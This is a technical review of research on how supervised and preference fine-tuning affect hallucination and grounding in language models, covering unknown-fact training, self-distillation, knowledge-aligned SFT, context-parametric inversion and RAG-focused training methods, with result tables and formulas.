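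| Unknown | Never | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions, and tested the model on separate questions that the training facts couldn't help it answer. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. At the best stopping point, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples from the training set barely changed its accuracy at that point. After 50 passes it had learned all the examples, and the more Unknown examples the set contained, the lower the model's accuracy was. A model trained only on Unknown examples got 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions right at its best stopping point but 55.8% after 50 passes.

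A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half of a training set is Unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. The measured accuracy after training on such a set fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell on seven types of question absent from training, so learning where an obscure place is could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to give answers that were not based on what it knew.

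Training on MaybeKnown examples gave 43.6% accuracy overall, compared with 40.5% for training only on the safest facts, the HighlyKnown examples. The gain came mainly from better answers to other MaybeKnown questions. Replacing the Unknown answers with "I don't know" also prevented the late decline.

These results come from one model and one kind of short question. Most of the damage appeared many training passes after the best stopping point, so a developer can avoid much of it by stopping early. That is harder when training on a mixture of many tasks, because each may have a different best stopping point.

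### Guessing or forgetting

Fine-tuning on new facts could also lead a model to give wrong answers by damaging its knowledge of old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that this is a main cause of such errors. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning.

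Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts. In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it learned the Unknown facts, that accuracy fell to 78%. When the training data had no Unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which ended at about 85%, compared with 95–97% without Unknown facts. In these two models, accuracy on less securely known facts fell more, by 18 to 19 points.

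Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations: the model learns to guess, it runs out of capacity to store facts, or the new facts interfere with similar old ones. To test these, they taught the model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. A million facts about the places with realistic names lowered held-out accuracy by 39 points, but a million about those with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. If storage were the limit, both kinds should have done similar harm.

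They also replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with random ones. The four kinds of name, ordered from pure identifiers to fully name-like, had average similarities to real cities of 0.45, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71 in the base model. After training on 10,000 facts of each kind, held-out accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points respectively.

They explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each subject is a vector k and each answer a vector u. Learning a new fact changes the score of a possible answer y for an old subject by approximately

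change in score = η · ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where η is the learning rate, u_new is the vector of the new answer, and ū is the average answer vector weighted by the model's current predictions. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the vectors for Bergadena and Milan overlap. The model gets Milan wrong once the score of Greece passes that of Italy. Across many new facts, the risk depends on their number multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one, and on how large a lead the correct answer had. This predicts which kinds of name do more harm, but not how much harm they do.

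The experiment is good evidence for interference but weaker evidence against learned guessing. Every test question was about a fact the model knew, so a new habit of guessing about facts it didn't know would not show up. The model could also have learned to guess only when it saw a random identifier, which looks nothing like a real name.

### Preventing the forgetting

The remedy that Kaplan and colleagues propose is self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model restrains the later one. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy, and continued on known and Unknown facts together with the loss

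L = L_SFT + λ · KL(frozen copy ‖ current model)

The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the current model's next-token probabilities move away from the copy's. Its weight, λ, is 1 here. With this term, held-out accuracy fell by only about 2 points from its peak, to 91%. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary SFT.

Restricting changes to the weights helped much less than restricting changes to the output probabilities. The best weight-based method, LoRA, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. It ended at 83%, compared with 78% for ordinary SFT. Experiments that use such adapters may therefore understate the forgetting that full fine-tuning causes.

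If a developer doesn't need the model to learn new facts, another option is to update only its attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. The small Qwen model then learned just 1% of the Unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on the held-out ones. (One appendix says that restricting updates to the attention layers is not enough to prevent forgetting, but the paper's own table shows the opposite.)

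A more realistic test used 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction data set. AlpacaEval measures how often an automatic judge prefers the model's responses.

| Training of Qwen 2.5 1.5B on Alpaca | AlpacaEval | Held-out factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

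Under ordinary SFT, accuracy fell 7.4 points from the highest level any run reached, which is the figure the paper emphasises, but only about 2.6 points from the base model. The smaller figure probably understates the forgetting, because learning the format raises accuracy at first. Both drops are well below the 15 points in the artificial setting. Ordinary instruction data probably contains fewer new facts, and fewer that the model has to memorise.

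### Removing unknown facts from the training answers

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) change the target answers but keep the training method the same. They call their approach knowledge-aligned SFT because they try to restrict the answers to facts that the base model already knows. Their data set has 3,468 prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and their main base model is Qwen 3 4B.

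The two proposed ways to build the new answers are Evidence Rewrite and Recall Rewrite. In Evidence Rewrite, the base model drafts an answer to each factual prompt. GPT-4o mini splits the draft into claims, checks them against Wikipedia, and writes a new answer from the ones that pass. In Recall Rewrite, GPT-5 mini splits the original answer into claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The base model answers each question twice. The claim stays if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the answer without the rejected claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left. About 79% of the factual claims survived.

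The comparison also includes two earlier methods, FLAME, which uses the base model's own answers without checking them, and UNIT-cut, which removes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. All the models described 500 varied entities from the WildHalu benchmark and wrote biographies of 500 people. An automatic judge checked the claims in the descriptions against web search results and those in the biographies against Wikipedia, so a hallucination here is a claim that this evidence doesn't support.

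| Target answers | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: claims supported | Biography: refusals | Biography: claims supported | Biography: number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 76.6% | 4 | 36.0% | 5,061 |
| FLAME | 6 | 73.0% | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 |
| UNIT-cut | 0 | 81.2% | 3 | 45.1% | 5,043 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 80.1% | 6 | 42.3% | 3,663 |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 84.2% | 252 | 56.2% | 2,561 |

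Recall Rewrite produced the most reliable answers, but the model refused to write half of the biographies. The paper's FActScore, which averages the share of supported claims per response, rises from 34.1% to 76.4%, but it counts every refusal as fully supported. Without refusals, it rises from about 34% to 52%. The figures in the table imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported ones fell by half. UNIT-cut removed only about a third of the unsupported claims but lost almost no supported ones, so it may be the better choice where refusals are a serious problem.

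These methods differ in several ways. In a more controlled experiment, Becker and colleagues changed only the share of known claims among the factual claims in the training answers. Every version used the same 1,777 prompts with answers and included 302 refusals.

| Known claims in training answers | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: claims supported | Biography: refusals | Biography: claims supported |
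|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 84.7% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 45 | 78.7% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 22 | 79.0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The paper describes this as a benefit that grows with the share of known claims, but nearly all of the accuracy gain comes between 50% and 100%. The model did about as badly with half of the claims unknown as with all of them unknown, so partial cleaning may achieve little, although three settings on one model are too few to show where the benefit begins. Answers also contained an average of 16.5 claims in the 100% version, compared with 12.6 in the 0% version.

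The refusals on the biography test are the best evidence in these studies that models learn to guess. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but the one whose other training answers contained only known claims refused 214 biographies, while the one whose other answers contained only unknown claims refused 4. Interference between similar facts doesn't readily explain that difference. A model that learns to state facts it can't recall is likely to do the same when asked about an unfamiliar person. Guessing and forgetting can happen in the same training run, and self-distillation has been shown to reduce only the forgetting.

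Recall Rewrite also made the model more cautious on UnknownBench, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. On real questions with nouns replaced by random invented words, the share of unanswerable questions it refused rose from 51% with the original answers to 79%. But the reported precision and recall imply that it also refused about 47% of the answerable questions in that part, up from 24%. It refused 66% of unanswerable questions about invented concepts, up from 44%, and 64% of those with false premises, up from 57%. Its average on four general benchmarks was only 0.9 points lower. However, it refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

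### How much of this survives in production models

Apart from PaLM 2-S, the models these researchers fine-tuned have at most 8 billion parameters. A larger model stores more facts, so fewer of the target answers should be new to it. It might also memorise the new ones in fewer passes over the data, which would make stopping early less useful. None of the three studies tests either possibility.

Production models also go through further training after SFT. Becker and colleagues ran the biography test on the checkpoints that the developers of OLMo 3 7B published after each stage. The share of supported claims was 30.7% after SFT, 45.7% after preference training and 51.8% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Refusals rose from 9 to 200 and then to 229. The later stages seem to correct much of the guessing that remains after SFT, largely by making the model refuse more often,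 as Recall Rewrite does.

Recall Rewrite on the same OLMo base model reached 47.3% with 120 refusals, better than the official SFT checkpoint but worse than the final one. On WildHalu it scored 82.7%, higher than all three official checkpoints, including the final one at 78.5%. The official Qwen 3 4B Instruct model scored higher than the Recall Rewrite version on both tests. The training data differed in all these comparisons, and nobody has yet tested whether cleaner SFT data still helps after the later training stages. More data alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Qwen 3 4B trained on the much larger Tülu 3 collection had only 34.4% of its biography claims supported.

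According to Gekhman and colleagues, the Llama 3 team acted on the earlier findings by aligning its instruction-tuning examples with what the model knew from pretraining. Results from instruction tuning without this step may therefore not apply to commercial models whose developers already take it.

### Questions that the model can answer without the passage

Instruction tuning can lead a model to neglect supplied text even if every target answer is true and familiar. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two training examples. In the first, the passage mentions that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the model needs the passage to answer which instrument she played. In the second, the passage and question are about Einstein, and the model may be able to answer without the passage.

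Both examples teach the model to answer "violin", but they influence training at different times. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the token's score has size 1 − p. Suppose p starts at 0.05 for Emmy and 0.60 for Einstein. The gradients are then 0.95 and 0.40, so the Emmy example has more influence and the model learns to use the passage. Later, p might be 0.98 for Emmy and 0.90 for Einstein. The gradients are now 0.02 and 0.10, and the model can reduce the remaining loss on Einstein by relying more on memory. (These numbers are only illustrative. Goyal and colleagues prove a version of the argument for a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions.)

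During instruction tuning on Tülu, UltraChat and Alpaca, three base models (Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B) first became more likely, then less likely, to follow passages that contradicted what they had learned in pretraining. When the passages described invented world events, Llama 2's rate of following them rose from 40% to almost 90% early in training on Tülu, then gradually declined. Researchers call this pattern context-parametric inversion. It also appeared when the models were told to end the saying "Absence makes the heart grow..." with "heavy" instead of "fonder".

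Average scores on standard benchmarks, including one for reading comprehension, kept rising during this decline, so a developer who watched only those scores would miss it. Scores on the sayings test peaked well before the end of the first pass, so a short run offers less protection here than it did against the harm from Unknown facts.

Goyal and colleagues also ruled out some simpler causes. The decline persisted when they removed any overlap between the facts in training and in the tests, and when they trained only on the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that come with a passage. Including a passage in every example therefore doesn't prevent the decline if the model already knows many of the answers. Adding examples with altered facts helped on similar question-answering tasks but not on other kinds of conflict, such as the sayings.

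### Losing information in the prompt

Tuned models can also overlook a passage that doesn't conflict with anything they know. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asked eight base models from five families, and their official instruction-tuned versions, to retrieve it. Most of the eight made more errors after tuning.

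Removing the user and assistant markers, known as the chat template, eliminated most of the loss. Llama 2 13B Chat recalled 92.1% of the hidden words with the template and 95.8% without it. The tuned model could still find the sentence, but the markers made it less likely to. Models also gave less attention to the user's text when the template was in place. Artificially raising that attention increased Llama 2 13B Chat's recall to 93.8%, but slightly lowered its score on questions that also required arithmetic.

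Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to neglect supplied text from training examples that they can answer without it. By their attention-based measure, only 10% of instructions in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM depended strongly on the user's text. The team added a special marker to those instructions during training, and then to every test prompt. For Llama 2 7B trained on ShareGPT, recall of a sentence hidden in the prompt rose from 34% to 70%, but its rating for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. When the same model was trained on UltraChat, the marker slightly reduced recall, from 98.5% to 97.3%.

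This failure may be less of a problem in newer production models. In the same study's test with texts of up to 4,096 tokens, the official Llama 2 7B Chat model recalled 83% of the hidden words and Llama 3 8B Instruct recalled all of them. But the test only requires finding one sentence, which is much easier than using several passages correctly.

Training heavily on passage-based questions can make a model worse at following instructions. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that Vicuna 7B became more faithful to its sources after such training, but its instruction-following scores fell by 37.9%. Shorter answers explained only part of this drop.

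### Tests on more recent models

Newer models still have trouble with unhelpful or conflicting passages. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell from 71% to 59% with irrelevant text added, and to 56% with key names in the passage replaced to contradict what the model had learned. The experiment doesn't include the base model, so it can't show whether instruction tuning caused the problem.

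In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared the official base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models. They gave each model false statements about familiar facts. For example, they presented "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball" either as a single sentence or within a longer passage about his supposed basketball career. The table shows how often each model followed the false statement.

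| Model | Single sentence: base | Single sentence: tuned | Longer passage: base | Longer passage: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The tuned models relied more on memory, as the account by Goyal and colleagues would predict, but the difference was large only for the single sentence. Most passages in a RAG system are more like the longer version, so the effect there may be small. But the longer passages also repeated the false claim, which alone could have made them more persuasive. The study has no checkpoints from the middle of training, so we can't tell whether reliance on the text first rose and then fell.

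Pandere and colleagues regard the change as greater robustness because the statements were false, but in grounded answering the same behaviour is a fault. They also found that largely the same attention heads controlled whether the model relied on the text or its memory before and after tuning, and that only the heads' influence changed. This finding and the recovery that Wang and colleagues saw without the chat template suggest that tuned models can still use a passage and that further training could lead them to do so again.

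## Training a model to answer from supplied passages

If an instruction-tuned model neglects supplied text, training it on examples whose answers depend on a passage can teach it to use the text again. Published training sets of this kind range from a few hundred examples to several hundred thousand. Their designers decide which passages to include, who writes the answers, and whether to show the model bad answers as well as good ones.

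### Building the training set

A model has little need for the passage when it can already answer the question. To avoid such questions, Song and colleagues grouped questions from three existing data sets into clusters and had Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, rate each cluster from 1 to 7 for how hard its questions were to answer without additional information. They then drew about 10,000 questions from the clusters rated 4 or higher.

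The next step is to attach passages that contain the answer. Song and colleagues retrieved 100 documents for each question from Wikipedia and Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and picked five that covered the reference answers as well as the full hundred did. A developer who needs answers about a single document can start from the passages instead. *Winning Big with Small Models* (Lewis, White and colleagues, 2025) did this for a customer-support assistant for a Samsung television, using a language model to write two questions and answers about each of 208 sections of the user manual.

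Search systems also return irrelevant passages and sometimes wrong ones, so the training set should include some of these. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* (2023), researchers tested 13 models on 480 questions. An answer scored well if it used every necessary fact from the passages and added nothing from elsewhere. Scores fell by an average of 7.7% when annotators altered facts in the passages, 12.3% when the researchers added irrelevant passages, and 17.8% with both changes. The much newer Qwen3 8B also lost accuracy when irrelevant text was present. Song and colleagues combined relevant and irrelevant documents in different ways and shuffled their order, which turned 10,000 questions into about 70,000 examples. In some examples, no document contained the answer, and the target was a refusal.

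The target answer should contain all the relevant facts in the passages and nothing else. Song and colleagues had GPT-4 assemble it from the reference claims, with a citation after each statement. The model learns citations and wording together, because a citation is a few more tokens to predict. Citations also let a program check each statement against the passage it cites instead of all of them.

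The last step is to check the answers and correct or remove unsupported ones. The results depend heavily on the checker. Lewis and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer 534 questions that people had written about the television manual. They then fine-tuned the same model on these answers, with or without corrections. The table gives each fine-tuned model's FactScore, the share of claims in its answers that the manual supports.

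| Who corrected the training answers | FactScore |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 88.0% |
| A researcher | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | 89.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.0% |

The test had only 50 questions, so gaps of one or two points mean little, but corrections by Llama 3 70B seem to have made the results worse overall. None of the four versions beat the model without fine-tuning, which scored 90.8%. Training on passage-based answers therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, even when the answers are carefully corrected.

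### A complete training record

A record for the Harlow Bridge might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer only from the passages. Cite a passage for each claim. |
| Passage 1, "Harlow Bridge" | The Harlow Bridge opened on schedule in 1932. A second deck was added in 1957. |
| Passage 2, "Harlow Road Bridge" | The Harlow Road Bridge opened in 1935, a year late. It cost £40,000. |
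| Question | When did the Harlow Bridge open, and has it grown since? |
| Target answer | It opened in 1932 (passage 1) and gained a second deck in 1957 (passage 1). |
| Support check | Two claims, both supported by the cited passage |
| Rejected answer | It opened in 1935 (passage 2) and hasn't grown since. |

For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the instruction, passages and question form the prompt, and the loss covers the target answer, including its citations. The developer stores the support check separately. Only preference training requires the rejected answer.

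The second passage is a distractor about a different bridge, and its title should help the model distinguish the two. If the writer's first draft had said that the bridge opened "in 1932, after four years of construction", the support check should have flagged the four years as unsupported. The developer could then delete the phrase or drop the record.

### Adding passages to ordinary instruction data

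The simplest change to instruction tuning is to put a relevant passage before each target answer. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) describes this method, called CINGS. The passage comes at the start of the assistant's turn, but only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, so the method is almost the same as ordinary SFT with the passage in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B did only slightly worse on average when the passage was moved into the prompt.

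Masking the passage, so that the training loss covers only the answer, matters more than where the passage is placed in the input. If a passage has 100 tokens and the answer has ten, a loss on both mostly trains the model to reproduce the passage. Llama 2 7B trained with that loss averaged 53.7% across 11 question-answering tests, compared with 59.2% for CINGS, which masks the passage. The model trained on both did better than CINGS when it had to answer without passages. The researchers think it had stored some of the passages' content in its weights.

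The researchers trained three base models on 29,000 examples, each of which included at least one relevant passage. They trained the comparison models on the same amount of data without passages. All the models received passages in the main tests. The results for NQ Conflict, one of two tests chosen because models often fail to use the passage, are reported separately.

| Base model | All 11 tests: standard | All 11 tests: CINGS | NQ Conflict: standard | NQ Conflict: CINGS |
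|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9% | 59.2% | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2% | 66.5% | 58.2% | 71.0% |

Scores rose by 5.5 points on average, but some fell. Llama 2 dropped from 69.8% to 60.2% on T-REx, a test of simple facts, and Qwen 2.5 dropped from 60.0% to 54.2% on HotpotQA, which requires combining passages. The standard models had seen no passages during fine-tuning, so some of the average gain may come from familiarity with the format.

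These scores are a poor measure of how often the models invent facts. On ten of the 11 tests, an answer counts as correct if the expected answer appears anywhere in it, so a reply with the right opening date and an invented cost would get full marks. The 2023 tests of 13 models had already shown that high accuracy of this kind doesn't ensure good grounding.

An experiment with images gives more direct evidence. The researchers used their fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B as the language component of systems that describe images. They counted a claim as a hallucination if the image or its reference caption didn't support it. With CINGS, the share of correct claims in the captions rose from 52.6% to 57.2%, while the share of reference details the captions covered stayed at 56.5%.

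Without passages, the CINGS models relied on their parametric knowledge and did about as well as the standard models or worse. The researchers suggest keeping both versions and switching between them based on whether a passage is available. This would work for a system that can detect when its search has failed, but a search that returns irrelevant passages looks much like a successful one.

The advantage of CINGS also shrank as the number of retrieved passages grew. The researchers suspect that the model relies too readily on irrelevant passages, which would be unsurprising because they kept only training examples with relevant passages.

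### Passages that contradict what the model knows

If a passage says that the capital of France is Lyon and the target answer is "Lyon", the model can't lower the loss by recalling Paris. Training on such counterfactual passages should therefore teach it to answer from the passage. Goyal and colleagues found that this helped on similar question-answering tasks but not on other kinds of conflict between a passage and what the model has memorized.

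The CINGS researchers built a counterfactual version of their 29,000 examples. They used GPT-4o to generate a plausible wrong answer to each question, then a supporting passage of about 100 words in the style of Wikipedia. To check each passage, they had GPT-4o choose, in a fresh conversation, whether it supported the correct answer or the wrong one. More than 95% of the passages passed. The whole set cost $78 to generate.

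Another version used passages about invented subjects, which the model could not already know about, as would be the case with the Harlow Bridge. The table compares versions of Llama 2 7B trained on each kind of passage.

| Passages in training | All 11 tests | NQ Conflict | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 54.1% | 69.0% |
| True | 59.2% | 75.1% | 72.1% |
| Counterfactual | 53.6% | 62.6% | 59.1% |
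| About invented subjects | 47.1% | 47.0% | 50.8% |

(The paper gives 49.1% as the last average, but its individual scores average 47.1%.)

Training on counterfactual passages raised the conflict test score by 8.5 points over training without passages, but training on true passages raised it much more. The model trained on counterfactual passages also lost about 10 points on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A model can use both the passage and its memory when the passage is true, so one that has learned to disregard its memory may do worse on such questions. That can't explain why training on true passages also led to a higher score on the conflict test.

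The difference may come from the text itself, since a short passage that GPT-4o wrote around one answer is probably easier to read than real Wikipedia text, and the model may have learned less from it. The researchers didn't test true passages written by GPT-4o, which would have separated the effect of false content from that of synthetic writing. For now, the result is a reason not to replace true passages with counterfactual ones, but it doesn't rule out adding some to the mixture.

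Counterfactual training could also make a model more likely to pass on errors in the retrieved text.

### A true passage beside a false one

*Finetune-RAG* (Lee, Lin and Tan, 2025) trains a model to ignore false passages. Each of its 1,653 examples has a question, a genuine excerpt from a source such as a legal document or news article, and a false counterpart written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o also wrote the target answer, using only the genuine excerpt.

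They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 80% of the examples for 20 steps, or about one pass through the data, and then tested it on about 165 others. The share of answers that added no details to the genuine excerpt rose from 77.0% to 98.2%, so the number with added details fell from about 38 to 3. Ratings for helpfulness and depth also improved. GPT-4o made all of these judgments and was told to accept partial answers as accurate if they added nothing to the genuine excerpt.

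It is unclear how the fine-tuned model told the two passages apart. Lee and colleagues hoped it would use clues that people notice, such as an old date or a company with a similar name. But all the false passages in training and testing came from GPT-4o, while the true ones came from real documents. The model could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style, which would not help it spot an outdated web page written by a person. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their false passages may not resemble real retrieval errors.

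The target answers in this data set always follow one passage and leave out the other, so they can't teach a model to report both claims when equally credible sources disagree. If two such sources gave different years for the opening of the Harlow Bridge, 1932 and 1935, the best grounded answer would report both.

Lee and colleagues also tried wrapping the passages in XML-style tags to separate them more clearly. That version reached 97.0%, compared with 98.2% for plain text. They suggest that unstructured prompts may lead to deeper learning, but the gap is about two answers in 165, too small to support any explanation.

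### Answers from a stronger model or from the model itself

GPT-4o wrote the training answers for *Finetune-RAG*, and GPT-4 wrote them for Song and colleagues. Training a model on a stronger model's output is called knowledge distillation. It costs money and may teach the smaller model a style of answer it wouldn't normally produce. Lewis and colleagues compared distillation with self-training, in which a model is trained on its own answers.

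Researchers built two sets of 416 questions and answers about a television manual, one written by GPT-4o and the other by Llama 3 8B Instruct. GPT-4o corrected both sets, and the researchers used each to fine-tune a separate copy of the Llama model. Another version added 100 questions with irrelevant passages and answers explaining that the information was missing. Three linguistics students then judged each model's answers to 100 questions, half of them noisy questions from places like online shopping forums. A claim counted as a hallucination if the manual didn't contain it, and a justified "I don't know" could count as a good answer.

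| Model | FactScore | Answers with hallucinations | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no fine-tuning | 90.8% | 13 | 75 |
| Trained on GPT-4o's questions and answers | 91.2% | 9 | 78 |
| Trained on its own questions and answers | 92.1% | 7 | 82 |
| Trained on its own, plus 100 unanswerable questions | 94.6% | 6 | 91 |
| GPT-4o, no fine-tuning | 93.2% | 9 | 88 |

Only the version with unanswerable questions gave significantly more good answers than the original Llama model. The small difference between self-training and distillation was probably due to chance. On a larger test with the 534 human-written questions, distillation was instead slightly ahead, at 89.6% to 88.8%, but again the difference was not significant. So the study shows that self-training can match distillation on one manual, but not that it is better.

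Lewis and colleagues suggest that a model learns more reliably from text it finds familiar. They measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. For each manual section they compared the perplexity of the GPT-4o pairs with that of the Llama pairs:

ΔPP = PP(GPT-4o pair | section) − PP(Llama pair | section)

They then built two training sets, each with half its examples from each model. One used GPT-4o's pairs where ΔPP was lowest and Llama's where it was highest, and the other did the reverse. Training on the more familiar set gave a FactScore of 91.0%, significantly higher than the 88.3% from the less familiar set. This is consistent with the harm that unknown facts cause in closed-book training, although here the passage contained the answers and only the text was unfamiliar.

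Self-training still depended on the stronger model, because GPT-4o corrected the Llama answers. In the earlier experiment, having Llama 3 70B correct the answers gave worse results than leaving them uncorrected. The saving therefore comes from having Llama write the data, but checking it may still need a better model.

### Learning from good and bad answers

For preference training by DPO, each prompt x has a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and the loss is

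L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the probability under the current model, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before the training, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly changes in the ratios affect the loss. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of "It opened in 1932" while halving that of "It opened in 1935", the loss falls to 0.41. The loss depends on the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios, so it can also fall when both answers become less likely, if the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

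Song and colleagues call their use of this loss Trust-Align. To find realistic bad answers, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the original question sets and ran it on their 70,000 examples. About 41,000 of its answers had at least one of five faults: inaccurate or missing claims, an answer without evidence, a needless refusal, redundant citations, or citations that didn't support the statement. They ranked these answers by how severe and frequent their faults were and kept about the worst half, which gave them 19,000 pairs.

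The table shows TRUST-SCORE on three tests. This score is the average of F1 scores for refusals, answer correctness and citations. The prompted models received two worked examples but no fine-tuning.

| Model and test | Prompted | SFT only | Trust-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ASQA | 39.4 | 66.5 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, QAMPARI | 24.9 | 51.0 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, ELI5 | 14.7 | 44.8 | 44.9 |
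| Qwen 2.5 7B, ASQA | 62.9 | 65.8 | 68.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, QAMPARI | 44.0 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ELI5 | 36.5 | 44.0 | 45.0 |

The large gains for Llama over prompting are misleading because the prompted model refused nearly every question. The Qwen figures are a fairer guide. Trust-Align beat SFT in 26 of 27 comparisons across nine models and three tests, but only by about 2.6 points on average. Citations improved most consistently, in 25 of the 27. SFT alone produced most of the improvement over prompting, so a developer without a good source of rejected answers can still get much of the benefit.

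Building the pairs from a weaker model's real mistakes also worked slightly better than having GPT-4 find and fix errors in answers. With Llama 2 7B, Trust-Align scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher than the GPT-4 method on the three tests.

Trust-Align's lead over FRONT, an earlier method for training models to cite their sources, was much larger, at 12.6 to 36.0 points for Llama 3 8B. But FRONT's model lost many points on refusals because it answered almost every question, including hundreds whose answers weren't in its documents. FRONT's model scored higher on answer correctness for ASQA, with 62.3 compared with 53.9 for Trust-Align, partly because the Trust-Align model declined some answerable questions.

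### Preference training against "confirmation bias"

To train a model with DPO against partial and distorted answers, Ok and colleagues took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries, and added retrieved passages until the prompts were about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens long. Mixtral 8x7B marked the relevant passages and wrote all the answers. Each training pair paired a complete answer with either a partial or a distorted one, chosen at random.

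For example, one passage might give the date the Harlow Bridge opened, and another might mention its second deck. If a user asks about the bridge's history, the preferred answer covers both the opening and the second deck. A rejected answer might mention only the opening, or wrongly say that the bridge opened in 1942.

After training Llama 3 8B Instruct on these pairs, Ok and colleagues reported better accuracy on Natural Questions and fewer hallucinations on HaluBench, which tests answers based on documents. This is evidence that the training improved grounding, but not that it reduced confirmation bias in the psychological sense. Ok and colleagues didn't choose the training passages to contradict the answers the model would give without them, and their method has no step for recording those answers before training. Xie and colleagues recorded them by first asking their models each question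 without a passage.

The rejected answers also mix two faults. Avoiding a false date helps in any passage-based test, whether or not the model tends to ignore some passages. To show that the gains come from reducing a bias towards prior beliefs, researchers would have to record the model's answer before it sees the passages, then compare the gains on passages that agree with that answer and passages that don't. If training helped equally with both, it would have improved reading in general.

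### The loss of instruction following

In *Dancing in Chains*, Vicuna 7B's instruction-following score fell 37.9%, from 0.79 to 0.49, after training on data from Natural Questions, MS MARCO and a set of news summaries. The score fell by 22% even among answers that stayed about the same length.

The short training targets may be part of the problem. The Natural Questions answers in this data averaged 6 tokens and the news summaries 76, compared with 305 for ordinary instruction data. A model that learns to reply with only a date will probably be poor at helping people write.

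Training in the opposite order didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained LLaMA 7B first on passages and then on general instructions. Its faithfulness score for summaries and full-sentence answers, which measures whether the passages support them, fell from 0.82 after the first stage to 0.55 after the second.

They tried two remedies. One was to train on both kinds of data at once, with the same number of examples from each data set. The other, called RESET, starts from the resulting model. The model writes several answers to each prompt with different amounts of randomness, and automatic judges score them for task performance and for either faithfulness or instruction following. The model then trains for one more pass on the best answers, and the version in the table used only 2,000 of these.

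| Training of Vicuna 7B | Instruction following | Faithfulness: full sentences and summaries | Faithfulness: short extracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Vicuna | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Passage-based data only | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mixed data | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
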